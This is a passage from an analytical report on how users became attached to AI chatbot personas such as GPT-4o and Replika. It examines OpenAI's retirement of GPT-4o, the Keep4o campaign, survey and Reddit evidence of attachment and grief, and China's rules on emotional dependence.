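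The post did not mention the lawsuits. Small lists them with low usage among OpenAI's reasons, which is plausible, but the company did not say so. Low usage and better replacements could explain the decision on their own, but they explain the haste less well, since OpenAI had kept the model for six months and could have announced its end in the autumn.

Fifteen days is also hardly "plenty of notice". OpenAI promises developers at least three months' notice before it retires a chat version of a model, and it had given them 91 days for this one. Subscribers who had built a relationship or a daily habit around GPT-4o got about a sixth of that time.

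### What 0.1% means in people

BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a March 2026 podcast interview with Turley, gives a figure of 900 million weekly users, 0.1% of which is 900,000 people. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* estimated 800,000, which corresponds to a total of 800 million.

Both figures are approximate because OpenAI did not define its terms. If "users" meant the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, the total would be smaller. If half of weekly users do so, 0.1% of them is 450,000. But a daily count also leaves out people who use GPT-4o only on some days. If 900,000 people used it on an average day, and each of them used it every other day, the total would be 1.8 million. Between several hundred thousand and two million people were probably still choosing GPT-4o when OpenAI announced its retirement.

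Supporters of the model disputed the percentage in a petition of 2 February. They pointed out that free users could not select GPT-4o, and said that ChatGPT had for months been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

The first objection is a good one, because most of the users in OpenAI's total had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If, for illustration, 5% of users were paying, then 900,000 people would be 2% of those who had the option, which is still a small minority but twenty times the share OpenAI published. The figure also doesn't measure how many free users missed GPT-4o, because OpenAI had removed their access in August.

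The complaint about switching matters less when the 0.1% figure is used to measure attachment. Having to reselect GPT-4o would discourage people who mildly preferred it or did not notice the change, but someone who thought of it as a friend or partner had a strong reason to make the extra clicks. The figure therefore probably undercounts casual users more than it does attached subscribers. It also includes people who kept GPT-4o for ordinary work.

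The number supports OpenAI's claim that the model had become marginal to its business, but many people could still notice its removal. A service with 900,000 daily users would be large on its own, and Replika had reported only 2 million users in total in March 2023.

### The Keep4o campaign

People who wanted the model back had been using the hashtag #Keep4o since August. Thousands had done so by the time OpenAI first relented, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, which reports on a study of their posts. After the January notice, they returned to the petition from the previous April and brought it to more than 20,000 signatures. Some posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, and others filled the comments of a livestream with Altman.

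This time OpenAI kept to its retirement date. The campaigners had lost many of their allies from August because the model switcher had been working for months, subscribers had higher limits and a choice of models, and people who only wanted a friendlier ChatGPT could adjust its tone. The remaining demand was mostly for GPT-4o itself.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to keep GPT-4o going by setting up versions of it on their computers through the API. Those relying on the chat version could do so only until 17 February.

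On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They carried placards, brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in everyday life.

By then some of the campaign's demands had changed. The petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights and architecture for non-commercial research, so that others could preserve and study it. At the end of July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, called for the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition wanted it at least to promise publicly not to delete the model. In October a long-standing campaigner who goes by BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt a general archiving policy for retired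 models. He asked only for the trained model, not the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe.

The coalition argued that GPT-4o should be safe to publish because OpenAI's own published ratings from August 2024 listed it as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. But none of these categories covers the effect of long emotional conversations on vulnerable people, which is the subject of the lawsuits. A published copy would also have no router or parental controls unless whoever ran it added them, and OpenAI could not take it back.

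The original petition had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026, according to 量子位. It had passed 21,000 by mid-February, so it gained fewer than 3,000 in the next eight months. The October total is about one signature for every 38 of the estimated 900,000 daily users, though anyone could sign, including former users. The petition for the weights had 472 signatures. Few people may have signed it partly because weights are of little use to someone who just wants to open an app and find the same companion there. It had also been open for much less time and received much less attention.

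### The last versions in the API

OpenAI has been retiring the remaining versions for developers in stages. These are the dates for the main text versions, from its deprecation pages, with the two removals from ChatGPT for comparison.

| What users lost | Notice | End of access | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all users | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, paying users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
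| Chat version in the API (chatgpt-4o-latest) | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| Original version of May 2024 in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| Versions of August and November 2024 in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) observed that the notice for the final two is about half of the six months OpenAI normally promises, and that the entry gives no reason. OpenAI recommends that developers move to GPT-6 Luna. A few audio and transcription versions will last slightly longer, until 20 January and 26 February 2027.

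Developers have barely protested. A thread on OpenAI's community forum about the missing notice had drawn 200 views and no replies by mid-November 2026. A plea to keep GPT-4.1 until OpenAI offered "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement" had 177 views and eight replies. Attached users are unlikely to gather on a forum for programmers, so these figures are better evidence of how businesses reacted than of how those users did. On X, the campaign to save GPT-4o was trending again in October, shortly before the original version shut down. OpenAI had still not replied to the request that it promise to keep the weights.

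## What users were attached to, and how many were attached

People wanted GPT-4o back for different reasons. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments on the switch to GPT-5, quotes a Japanese user who called the old model something like "a friend of my heart". This user had cried all morning and begged OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. An English-speaking user wanted the same choice because GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. A better model might have satisfied the English speaker but would probably have done little for the Japanese user.

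### What counts as attachment

A user counts as attached only if they turn to a persona for comfort, not just answers, and want that persona rather than an equally capable one.

The idea comes from attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed from the 1950s onwards to explain infants' ties to their caregivers. An attached child stays close to the caregiver, runs to them when frightened, explores more boldly when they are near and protests when they leave. Psychologists later applied the theory to adult couples. A chatbot can fill some of the same roles, since it is always within reach and people turn to it when upset. But it can't protect anyone from physical danger, so it is debatable whether this is attachment in Bowlby's full sense.

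People can also miss a persona without being attached to it. Someone with a habit is annoyed when a familiar app changes, until a new routine forms. Someone who relies on a model for work loses prompts and methods that took months to refine, but will accept any tool that does the job. One respondent quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US poll from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, would switch to a better AI tool with "zero emotional response". In another Elon poll, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of American chatbot users said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, a worry about reliance that has little to do with affection.

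Liking a model's style is harder to separate from attachment, because a warm style is often what comforts people. Unlike someone who is attached, a user who only likes the style would be just as happy with another model that talked the same way.

Emotional dependence means relying on a persona so much that it crowds out other support or is hard to stop using. Someone who is fond of their Replika but also sees plenty of friends can be attached without being dependent. Someone can also be dependent without being attached. A respondent in the Elon poll described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without fear of judgment, but felt no relationship with it. If that person has no other outlet, they depend on the chatbot, even though a different one might serve equally well. A withdrawal could badly hurt people like this, and they might never sign a petition about it.

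Researchers also describe these bonds as parasocial, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for the one-sided intimacy viewers feel with television performers. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because they reply and may remember earlier conversations, but the relationship is still lopsided because only the user confides. Some users recognize this, including one who told the Elon pollsters that AI doesn't care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does".

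### What builds the bond

The usual explanations for users' attachment are a chatbot's constant availability, memory, praise and customisation. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) reproduces written answers in which users mention the first three. One person valued AI for being "always on standby", another trusted it because it "has learned me", and a third liked that it "uses words that uplift me". Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University professor who studies how people relate to machines, told Newsday that chatbots also give off social cues, which makes it natural to treat them as company.

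Acceptance seems to matter as well. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites interviews with 18 Replika users in which feeling accepted and understood without judgment was important to how the relationship developed. The researchers who did the interviews then followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that the bonds generally formed gradually, but people differed widely in how much they disclosed.

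These accounts show what people value in a chatbot, which may differ from what made them attached to it. An experiment can get closer to causes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to text, a voice with an emotionally distant personality or a voice with a more engaging one. They also varied whether people had personal conversations, practical ones or no set topic.

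Their results show the risk of inferring causes from ordinary use. The team had built classifiers, programs that automatically check conversations for emotional cues such as affectionate language or pet names. In everyday ChatGPT use, most of these classifiers detected their cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the experiment, where people could not choose between voice and text, text produced more emotional cues than even the engaging voice. In everyday use, people who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice.

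The engaging voice expressed more feeling than the distant one, but users did not clearly respond with more feeling. This suggests that an engaging personality is not enough to create a bond within four weeks. It is weaker evidence about what happens over a year, particularly because the researchers paid participants $100 and most did little more than the required minimum.

The evidence on customisation is also thin. In the Elon poll, 28% of people had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had given it a name and 16% had customised its personality. Phang and colleagues found that heavy ChatGPT users who had written custom instructions showed about as many emotional signs as those who had not. But users may write custom instructions only to get shorter answers, which is very different from designing a partner on Replika.

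### When a persona stops being the same one

Identity discontinuity is a user's perception that a persona is no longer the same one after a change. De Freitas and colleagues propose that this perception is a key mechanism behind users' reactions to the Replika update, and that changes in intimate behaviour are especially likely to trigger it. Because it depends on what the user perceives, a developer can't rule it out by pointing to the parts of the software that stayed the same. Still, users' reactions to different kinds of change give some idea of what they were attached to.

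Travis Butterworth and other Replika users seem to have been attached to how the persona treated them. Replika's filter is the closest example of a change that leaves the model's weights alone, yet Butterworth saw only a shell of Lily Rose, his Replika companion, afterward. The filter should have done much less damage if he had been attached to the underlying model, or to the avatar and his history with her. Its effect is hard to isolate, though, because some users may have been reacting to Luka's switch to a larger model at about the same time.

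OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had new weights, some of GPT-4o's warmth. Many subscribers accepted the newer models, but the remaining campaigners did not. In August 2025, one user had already written of a companion that ran on GPT-4o, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". The later imitation may not have been good enough, or these users may not have accepted any imitation. Users often called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such complaints with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and concluded that the change was in something other than empathy. If that is right, users were missing something that a clinical rating of empathy would not measure, such as familiar phrasing or a particular sense of humour.

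A blind test would help show whether users cared about the persona's origin as well as its behaviour. If they could not tell an imitation from GPT-4o but rejected it once they learned what it was, then they cared about both, much as someone might refuse an exact copy of a lost wedding ring. Users who noticed the router in September 2025 did so partly because the answers sounded different, so their complaints can't show whether origin mattered to them too.

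When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users kept their past conversations but lost the model. They still protested, which suggests that a shared history isn't enough to carry a persona over to a new model, though it may be necessary. Neither episode shows what happens when a persona loses only its memory. In Wu's study of Keep4o posts, 11% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited personalised support or shared history, and 63% of those also cited trust or the relationship. The 11% probably understates how much memory matters, because these users still had their past conversations and so had little reason to mention them. Erasing a Replika's memory would probably be worse, because memory is much of what distinguishes one person's Replika from another's.

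Moving a persona to another company's app preserves, at best, its name, instructions and memories. Users disagree about whether the persona survives the move. Banks found that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some people recreated their companions on other services, while others mourned theirs as dead. Lai (2026) cites this earlier research in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* and notes that Keep4o posts contain few stories of moving elsewhere. Lai concludes that these users saw their companions as bound to OpenAI's platform.

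That conclusion is doubtful, because people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o. The later campaign for GPT-4o's weights also counts against it. Anyone who hopes to run those weights on another computer must think the persona could survive without OpenAI, as long as the model is the same. These users were probably attached to the model, whereas many Replika users were attached to a way of being treated. A developer that preserves only one of these may still lose the users who cared about the other.

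### The reasons in the Keep4o posts

Lai tried to measure the mix of motives in the August protest. The study covers 1,482 English-language posts on X, including replies, that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and checked it against ten codes, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get more work done. A post could receive several codes or none.

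About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the user relied on GPT-4o as a tool, and 27% expressed relational attachment. These figures include the 6.3% of posts that expressed both. Another 59% received none of the ten codes, so most posts under the hashtag gave no clear sign of either motive.

Even the 13% seems to overstate how many posts were about work. Of the 192 "instrumental" posts, only 55 received the code for productivity and one received the code for relying on the model to make decisions, so at least 136 received neither. Judging by the counts for individual codes, most of the group comes from a code called "personal relevance", which covers feeling validated, confident and understood. The two researchers also agreed less on this code than on most others, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Companionship therefore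 probably exceeded work as a theme by a wider margin than the headline figures show.

But these are shares of posts, and only 381 accounts wrote them. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted just once. People who join a campaign to save a model are also likely to care about it more than other users. The 27% can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o.

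Lai also found that anger about lost choice was partly separate from attachment. Of the 31 posts that used strongly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief and friendship were no more common in those 31 posts. The sample is tiny, but the findings fit the idea that a choice of models could calm some protesters who were not especially attached to any one of them.

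Wu's study is much larger and also covers the second removal. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two of these categories.

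Of the posts that cited GPT-4o's style as a reason for valuing it, only 11% gave no other reason, and 42% also cited trust or the relationship. This overlap makes it hard to separate users who liked how the model talked from those who were attached to it. Wu's relational posts make up 15% of all posts clear enough to classify, well below Lai's 27%. The difference is weak evidence that attachment faded, because the two studies used different coding rules and Wu left out replies.

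### How many people were attached

The best-known figure comes from an Elon University poll, which The Washington Post featured on 2 September 2026. *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* reports that 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, though the figure strictly covers only adults who use the internet. Rainie and Husser (2026) explain in a methodology statement for *The Rise of AI Companions* that the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 adults in May 2026 and gave the full questionnaire to the 1,000 who qualified.

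To be counted in the group, a person only had to have used AI in the past six months for one of seven purposes, one of which was entertainment. Someone who had asked ChatGPT for a few jokes would have counted, although Elon's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), calls these interactions "significant". Entertainment was the most common purpose, at 66% of the group, while 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat.

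The follow-up questions are more useful. In this group, 31% considered AI a friend, which is about 8% of all internet-using adults. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, or about 6.5% of internet-using adults, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. But the question was about AI in general, and nearly half of the group regularly used more than one chatbot, so some of those who would miss it a lot might be content with a different one.

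OpenAI's figure is far lower. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, that was 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for something close to emotional dependence, such as an exclusive attachment that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The estimate would therefore miss contented users who talked fondly to ChatGPT and had full lives otherwise, as well as attached users who discussed only recipes that week. It could also be too high. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people without it than with it, and OpenAI warned that its numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

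Phang and colleagues studied emotional use among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers that detect signs of such use. The top tenth showed these signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses from heavy voice users and a random sample of other voice users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

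That survey came closer than the others to measuring attachment to a persona, with separate questions on whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT for a time, to hear its voice change or to see its "personality" change. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes, heavy users slightly more so. However, people chose whether to answer, and the survey dates from November 2024, before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

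| Source | Population | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal, social or entertainment uses in six months | 27% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | About 6.5% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a given week | Signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
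| Phang and colleagues | About 6,000 heavy voice users | Emotional signs in conversations | Regular only in the top tenth |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Replika users | Romantic relationship with the companion | About half |
| Lai | English #Keep4o posts, August 2025 | Language of relational attachment | 27% of posts |

The Elon poll's figure is 180 times OpenAI's, but the two aren't comparable. The poll counted people who remembered using AI in a certain way at any point in six months, while OpenAI counted people whose messages in a single week looked worrying. The two 27% figures in the table also measure unrelated things. The Replika figure is high because people download that app to have a companion. OpenAI's 0.1% figure for GPT-4o measured use of the model, not attachment to it.

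None of these sources measures how many people are attached to a particular persona. For general-purpose chatbots in the United States, the share of internet-using adults with such an attachment is probably below the 6.5% who would miss personal conversations with AI a lot, since some of them would accept a substitute. It is probably above OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, because OpenAI was looking only for the more troubling cases. A better estimate would require asking people which persona they would miss and whether they would accept another in its place.

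## Evidence of grief and distress after a withdrawal

Interviews and petitions show that losing a persona badly upset some people. To learn whether the withdrawals made users more distressed in general, researchers need to know how those users felt beforehand. Most have looked on Reddit, where people had been writing about Replika and ChatGPT long before the withdrawals.

### How Reddit posts changed

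The largest comparison, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article on Harvard's news site, they analysed 54,861 posts from forums devoted to the two products, covering the 30 days before and the 30 days after each update. They classed each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its dominant emotion, and recorded whether it explicitly expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

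| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Rise | Ratio | Loss posts that mention mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | 25 points | 2.9 | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | 13 points | 1.7 | About 15% |

After the updates, the share of negative posts almost tripled for Replika and grew by about two-thirds for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About six in ten Replika posts and two in three ChatGPT posts were still neutral or positive.

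Boles links the larger shift for Replika to the app's focus on intimate relationships, which is plausible, but the two withdrawals also differed in length. Luka kept its filter for the entire 30 days, while OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users within the first week. Most of the later ChatGPT posts therefore come from a period when subscribers could use the old model again, and the rise might have been larger if OpenAI had not restored it. The Replika figure may also understate the change, because users were already complaining in January about unwanted sexual messages and rumoured restrictions.

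Changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the Replika forum had only 5,000 posts in the later period, the margin of error on the 38% would be about 1.3 points, or somewhat more if a few people wrote many of the posts. It is much harder to tell who the posts represent.

### Posts that mention mental health

About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". Posts expressing loss were only some of the posts on the forum, and only some users post there, so the 20% doesn't mean that one in five Replika users had a mental health crisis.

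If the forum had 1,000 posts in the month after the filter and 200 of them expressed this kind of loss, 20% of those 200 would be 40 posts, or 4% of the total. Fewer than 40 people might have written them, because a few active members can account for many of the posts, as in Lai's Keep4o collection.

A mention of mental health does not necessarily indicate a symptom either. The Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with helping with depression, for example, was describing an illness that came before the withdrawal. De Freitas noted that the research captures only linguistic markers, not clinical assessments.

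Replika users were also discussing mental health and related issues on Reddit long before the filter. Scientific American describes a study by Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues of nearly 600 such posts from 2017 to 2021. Many users praised the app for supporting them with existing conditions and making them feel less alone. These users may have more to lose when a companion changes, but they will also write about depression at other times. To measure the effect of a withdrawal, researchers would need to compare how often such posts appeared before and after it.

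### Other explanations for the rise

De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, and says he doesn't know how much of the effect comes from differences between people, such as having fewer offline friends. This limits how far anyone can generalise from the posts to all users, but it can't explain the rise if the same kinds of people were posting before and after the updates.

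The mix of people posting may have changed, though. Suppose the regulars on the Replika forum were no unhappier after the filter than before, and 13 of every 100 posts they wrote were still negative. If newcomers added 40 negative posts for every 100 from regulars, 53 of the 140 posts would be negative, or 38%. On the ChatGPT forum, 20 extra negative posts per 100 would raise the share from 20% to 33%.

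Surges of that size are possible after updates that made international news. The newcomers' distress could still be real, since someone who had quietly used Replika for years might post for the first time after losing it. But the figures would then reflect a change in who came to the forum that month rather than a rise in unhappiness among users in general. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following the same accounts through both periods.

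Some of the negative posts must also have been about the product, since people with no attachment to GPT-4o still had plenty of complaints about the launch of GPT-5. Attachment probably explains only part of the 13-point rise for ChatGPT. Even among posts with the Keep4o hashtag, Lai's automated search for the language of grief, friendship and betrayal matched only about 14%, though Lai considers such counts rough lower bounds. Replika's users also had an ordinary consumer complaint, because many had paid for a feature that Luka then removed.

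Sadness is better evidence of attachment than anger or general negativity, because people seldom grieve over a bad deal. One person in Lai's collection wrote, "I am in full grief mode today," and wished there had been a chance to say goodbye to "Hugh", a companion that ran on GPT-4o. Lai cautions that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate or stylise their grief. Users also had a reason to exaggerate, because OpenAI had shown that it would respond to protest.

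Another possibility is that Replika users were becoming more distressed anyway. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Yuan et al. (2025) compared Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 active Replika users from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. The users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people. Such a gradual decline could add to the distress in any given month, but it could hardly raise the negative share from 13% to 38% between one month and the next.

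Users also sometimes perceive a change when the developer has not announced one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of discussions about models reported a drift in personality within the same model version. Some posts about a companion becoming "someone else" would therefore have appeared without any update. Again, this would probably produce a steady background of complaints rather than a sudden jump.

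Misclassified posts are a further concern, because researchers usually need software to sort collections this large. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used a small version of GPT-5 to find posts about the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI companion. In a trial on 500 posts, the program flagged 68, while the researchers counted 50. On the full collection of 307,717 posts, it flagged 86,551, or 28%, about twice its rate in the trial. If the researchers' rate of 10% held for the full collection, the true number would be about 31,000.

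Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew their conclusions from about 800 posts they analysed by hand, so this matters little for their study. It matters more to anyone who cites the larger number as a count of people's losses. A before-and-after comparison is less vulnerable, because if a program makes the same proportion of mistakes in both periods, the difference looks smaller than it is. Mistakes would exaggerate the difference only if the program became more likely to mislabel neutral posts as negative after the update.

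None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Two companies made unrelated changes two and a half years apart, and both times more people wrote about loss in the following month. The withdrawals very probably caused many of those posts. But counting posts can't establish how many users grieved, how badly or for how long.

### Surveys and experiments

De Freitas and colleagues' 2024 working paper on Replika draws on surveys and experiments as well as forum posts. They found that perceiving a companion as no longer the same one predicted both mourning and a lower opinion of the new version than of the original, and their experiments supported this. The result is hard to explain by price or quality alone, because a customer who only felt cheated would have no particular reason to care whether the companion was still the same one.

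Active users expected that they would mourn their Replika more than any other technology. This is weaker evidence, because people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

A study unconnected with the one by De Freitas and colleagues looked at how companies' control over companions affects users even when nothing has been withdrawn. Кулецкая (2026) described it in *Близость по запросу*, a column for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, as research on more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and a survey of 600 Americans. The study is almost certainly *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026), which analysed 1,131 posts and surveyed 610 people. The journal, *Psychology & Marketing*, is the same.

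Abboud and colleagues found that a companion's warmth and constant availability were associated with less vulnerability and greater well-being. Its emotional abilities and the company's control over it were associated with more vulnerability and lower well-being, because they made users feel that power in the relationship was unequal. Кулецкая gives the example of a virtual friend that suddenly answers coldly after a developer adjusts some settings. Abboud and colleagues did not compare users before and after such a change, so their results are not evidence of grief. The results suggest that the possibility of a withdrawal may trouble people who never experience one, but this is uncertain because people who already feel vulnerable may be more inclined to worry about the company.

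### What the systematic review found

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, tried to gather the published research on what happens when people lose an AI companion or its developer alters it. They searched four databases in July 2026 and found 1,450 records, including 473 duplicates. They excluded another 810 based on titles and abstracts, then assessed 160 full texts and rejected 146, leaving 14 studies. Half of these looked only at Replika.

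Across these studies, users described distress at separation, depressive symptoms, isolation and grief after updates, content filters or shutdowns. Some called the loss a death, or a murder by the developers. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues concluded that people describe such experiences in similar terms to a breakup or a bereavement, but claimed little more.

The available studies found associations but did not establish causes. Users' earlier loneliness or isolation might explain part of their distress, and the studies could not separate its effect from that of the withdrawal. The researchers also did not diagnose anyone with depression or an anxiety disorder. The symptoms come mainly from interviews and online posts, and in some cases from the researchers' own theoretical discussion. Many of the samples were small, and four of the studies drew on between 21 and 58 people. *Can Generative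 AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes this as a general problem in research on chatbot relationships, where most studies use small convenience samples or current users who chose to take part.

Some of the 14 studies are also less relevant to withdrawals. At least three did not examine an actual disruption, including one that combined a survey of companion users with an analysis of nearly 29,000 online film reviews. Another of the 14 was about sexual harassment by Replika. The largest survey covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, and about half of those who used social chatbots reported missing the chatbot after several days. These users missed a chatbot that was still available, which is different from losing one because a company withdrew it.

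Alcívar Ponce and colleagues rated 13 of the 14 studies as high quality, but they judged each study by the standards of its own method, so a careful set of 25 interviews can rate highly without showing how common grief is. They also searched only open-access work, which may have excluded relevant papers. None of the 14 studies is by De Freitas and colleagues, so the Reddit comparison is additional evidence.

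Another group of researchers were similarly cautious about the language people use for these bonds. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on their review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They accepted that people form personally meaningful connections, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Calling oneself addicted to a companion may therefore describe the experience well without being a diagnosis.

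### Disenfranchised grief

Disenfranchised grief is grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. The grief researcher Kenneth Doka introduced the term in the 1980s. Common examples are grief for a pet, a former spouse or a secret lover. The mourner may have no funeral to attend and get no condolences or time off work. Friends may think the relationship was too slight to justify such sadness, or that it should not have existed.

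Losing an AI companion fits this description well. Travis Butterworth, for example, found it difficult to tell anyone that he was grieving for his Replika. Researchers usually infer this kind of grief from users' fear of ridicule, their reliance on anonymous forums and the lack of any customary way to mark the loss. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes one case in detail. Hollis corresponded for months with an autistic businesswoman she calls Andrea, who had spent six months with a Replika named Xander before a software update corrupted it.

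The term describes how others respond to a loss, not how severe the grief is, so it can apply to someone who is only mildly sad but gets no sympathy. It also does not require that the chatbot felt anything. People can grieve for a relationship in which only they had feelings, and may be embarrassed about their grief for that reason.

This embarrassment may lead people who can't talk to their families to post on Reddit instead, which makes grief seem more common on forums than it is among users as a whole. Others may be too ashamed to write about it even anonymously, so researchers never see their grief. The first effect is probably larger, because a forum about companions attracts the people who care most about them, but nobody has measured either.

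Some users also faced what psychologists call ambiguous loss, in which it is unclear whether someone is gone. After Luka added its filter, a user's Replika still had its name, face and memories, and the company might restore what the filter had removed, so the user could reasonably be unsure whether to mourn or wait.

### Users who moved on

In the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed, people who believed the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and move on to another companion or activity. Those who thought they could repair the companion often kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that the recreated companion would "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain."

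Certainty may help people recover, but someone who was less attached to begin with might also find it easier to accept that a companion was gone. Forum posts are a poor record of recovery because people who feel better have less reason to keep writing about what they lost. A study that covers only the first 30 days will also miss most of those who recover later.

Moving to another companion is also different from turning to other people. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that some users gradually spent more time with people after a disruption and some described regaining self-control, while others continued to grieve or withdrew from contact. They do not report how many users followed each course. In the review's study of 25 Replika users in Norway, updates and technical faults led to grief and ended some relationships with the chatbot, but users who leave an app have not necessarily found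 human company.

The best-controlled evidence about going without AI comes from a different group, active ChatGPT users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 of them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

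These results make it unlikely that a temporary loss of ChatGPT harms the average user's social life. They are much weaker evidence about attached users, since 84.4% of the participants named productivity as their most frequent use. The participants had also agreed to stop and knew they could return to the same assistant, whereas Replika and GPT-4o users had no choice and often didn't know whether the persona would come back. A few participants could also have become much lonelier despite the average improvement.

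Participants said they saw more of other people because they asked them for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, and because they had more attention to spare for company. Turning to other people may be harder for someone who started using an AI companion because they had nobody else to ask.

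## Other withdrawals: Soulmate, Doubao, Character.AI and later ChatGPT models

Luka and OpenAI each withdrew a persona with little or no warning, then partly restored it. In July 2026 the companies behind two of China's largest chatbots removed the companions that users had built, after about ten days' notice and under pressure from new state rules. Neither company had restored them by early September. OpenAI has also continued to retire ChatGPT models, with more notice than in August 2025 and apparently less protest.

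### China's rules on emotional dependence

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they do not involve such interaction.

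The main restriction is in article 8. In a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), it bars providers from indulging users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage the users' real relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* instead treats either dependence or damaged relationships as enough for a breach. The Japanese wording would be more lenient toward a provider whose user depends on a companion but still has a full social life. Article 10 separately bars providers from making dependence, or the replacement of human contact, a goal of the service.

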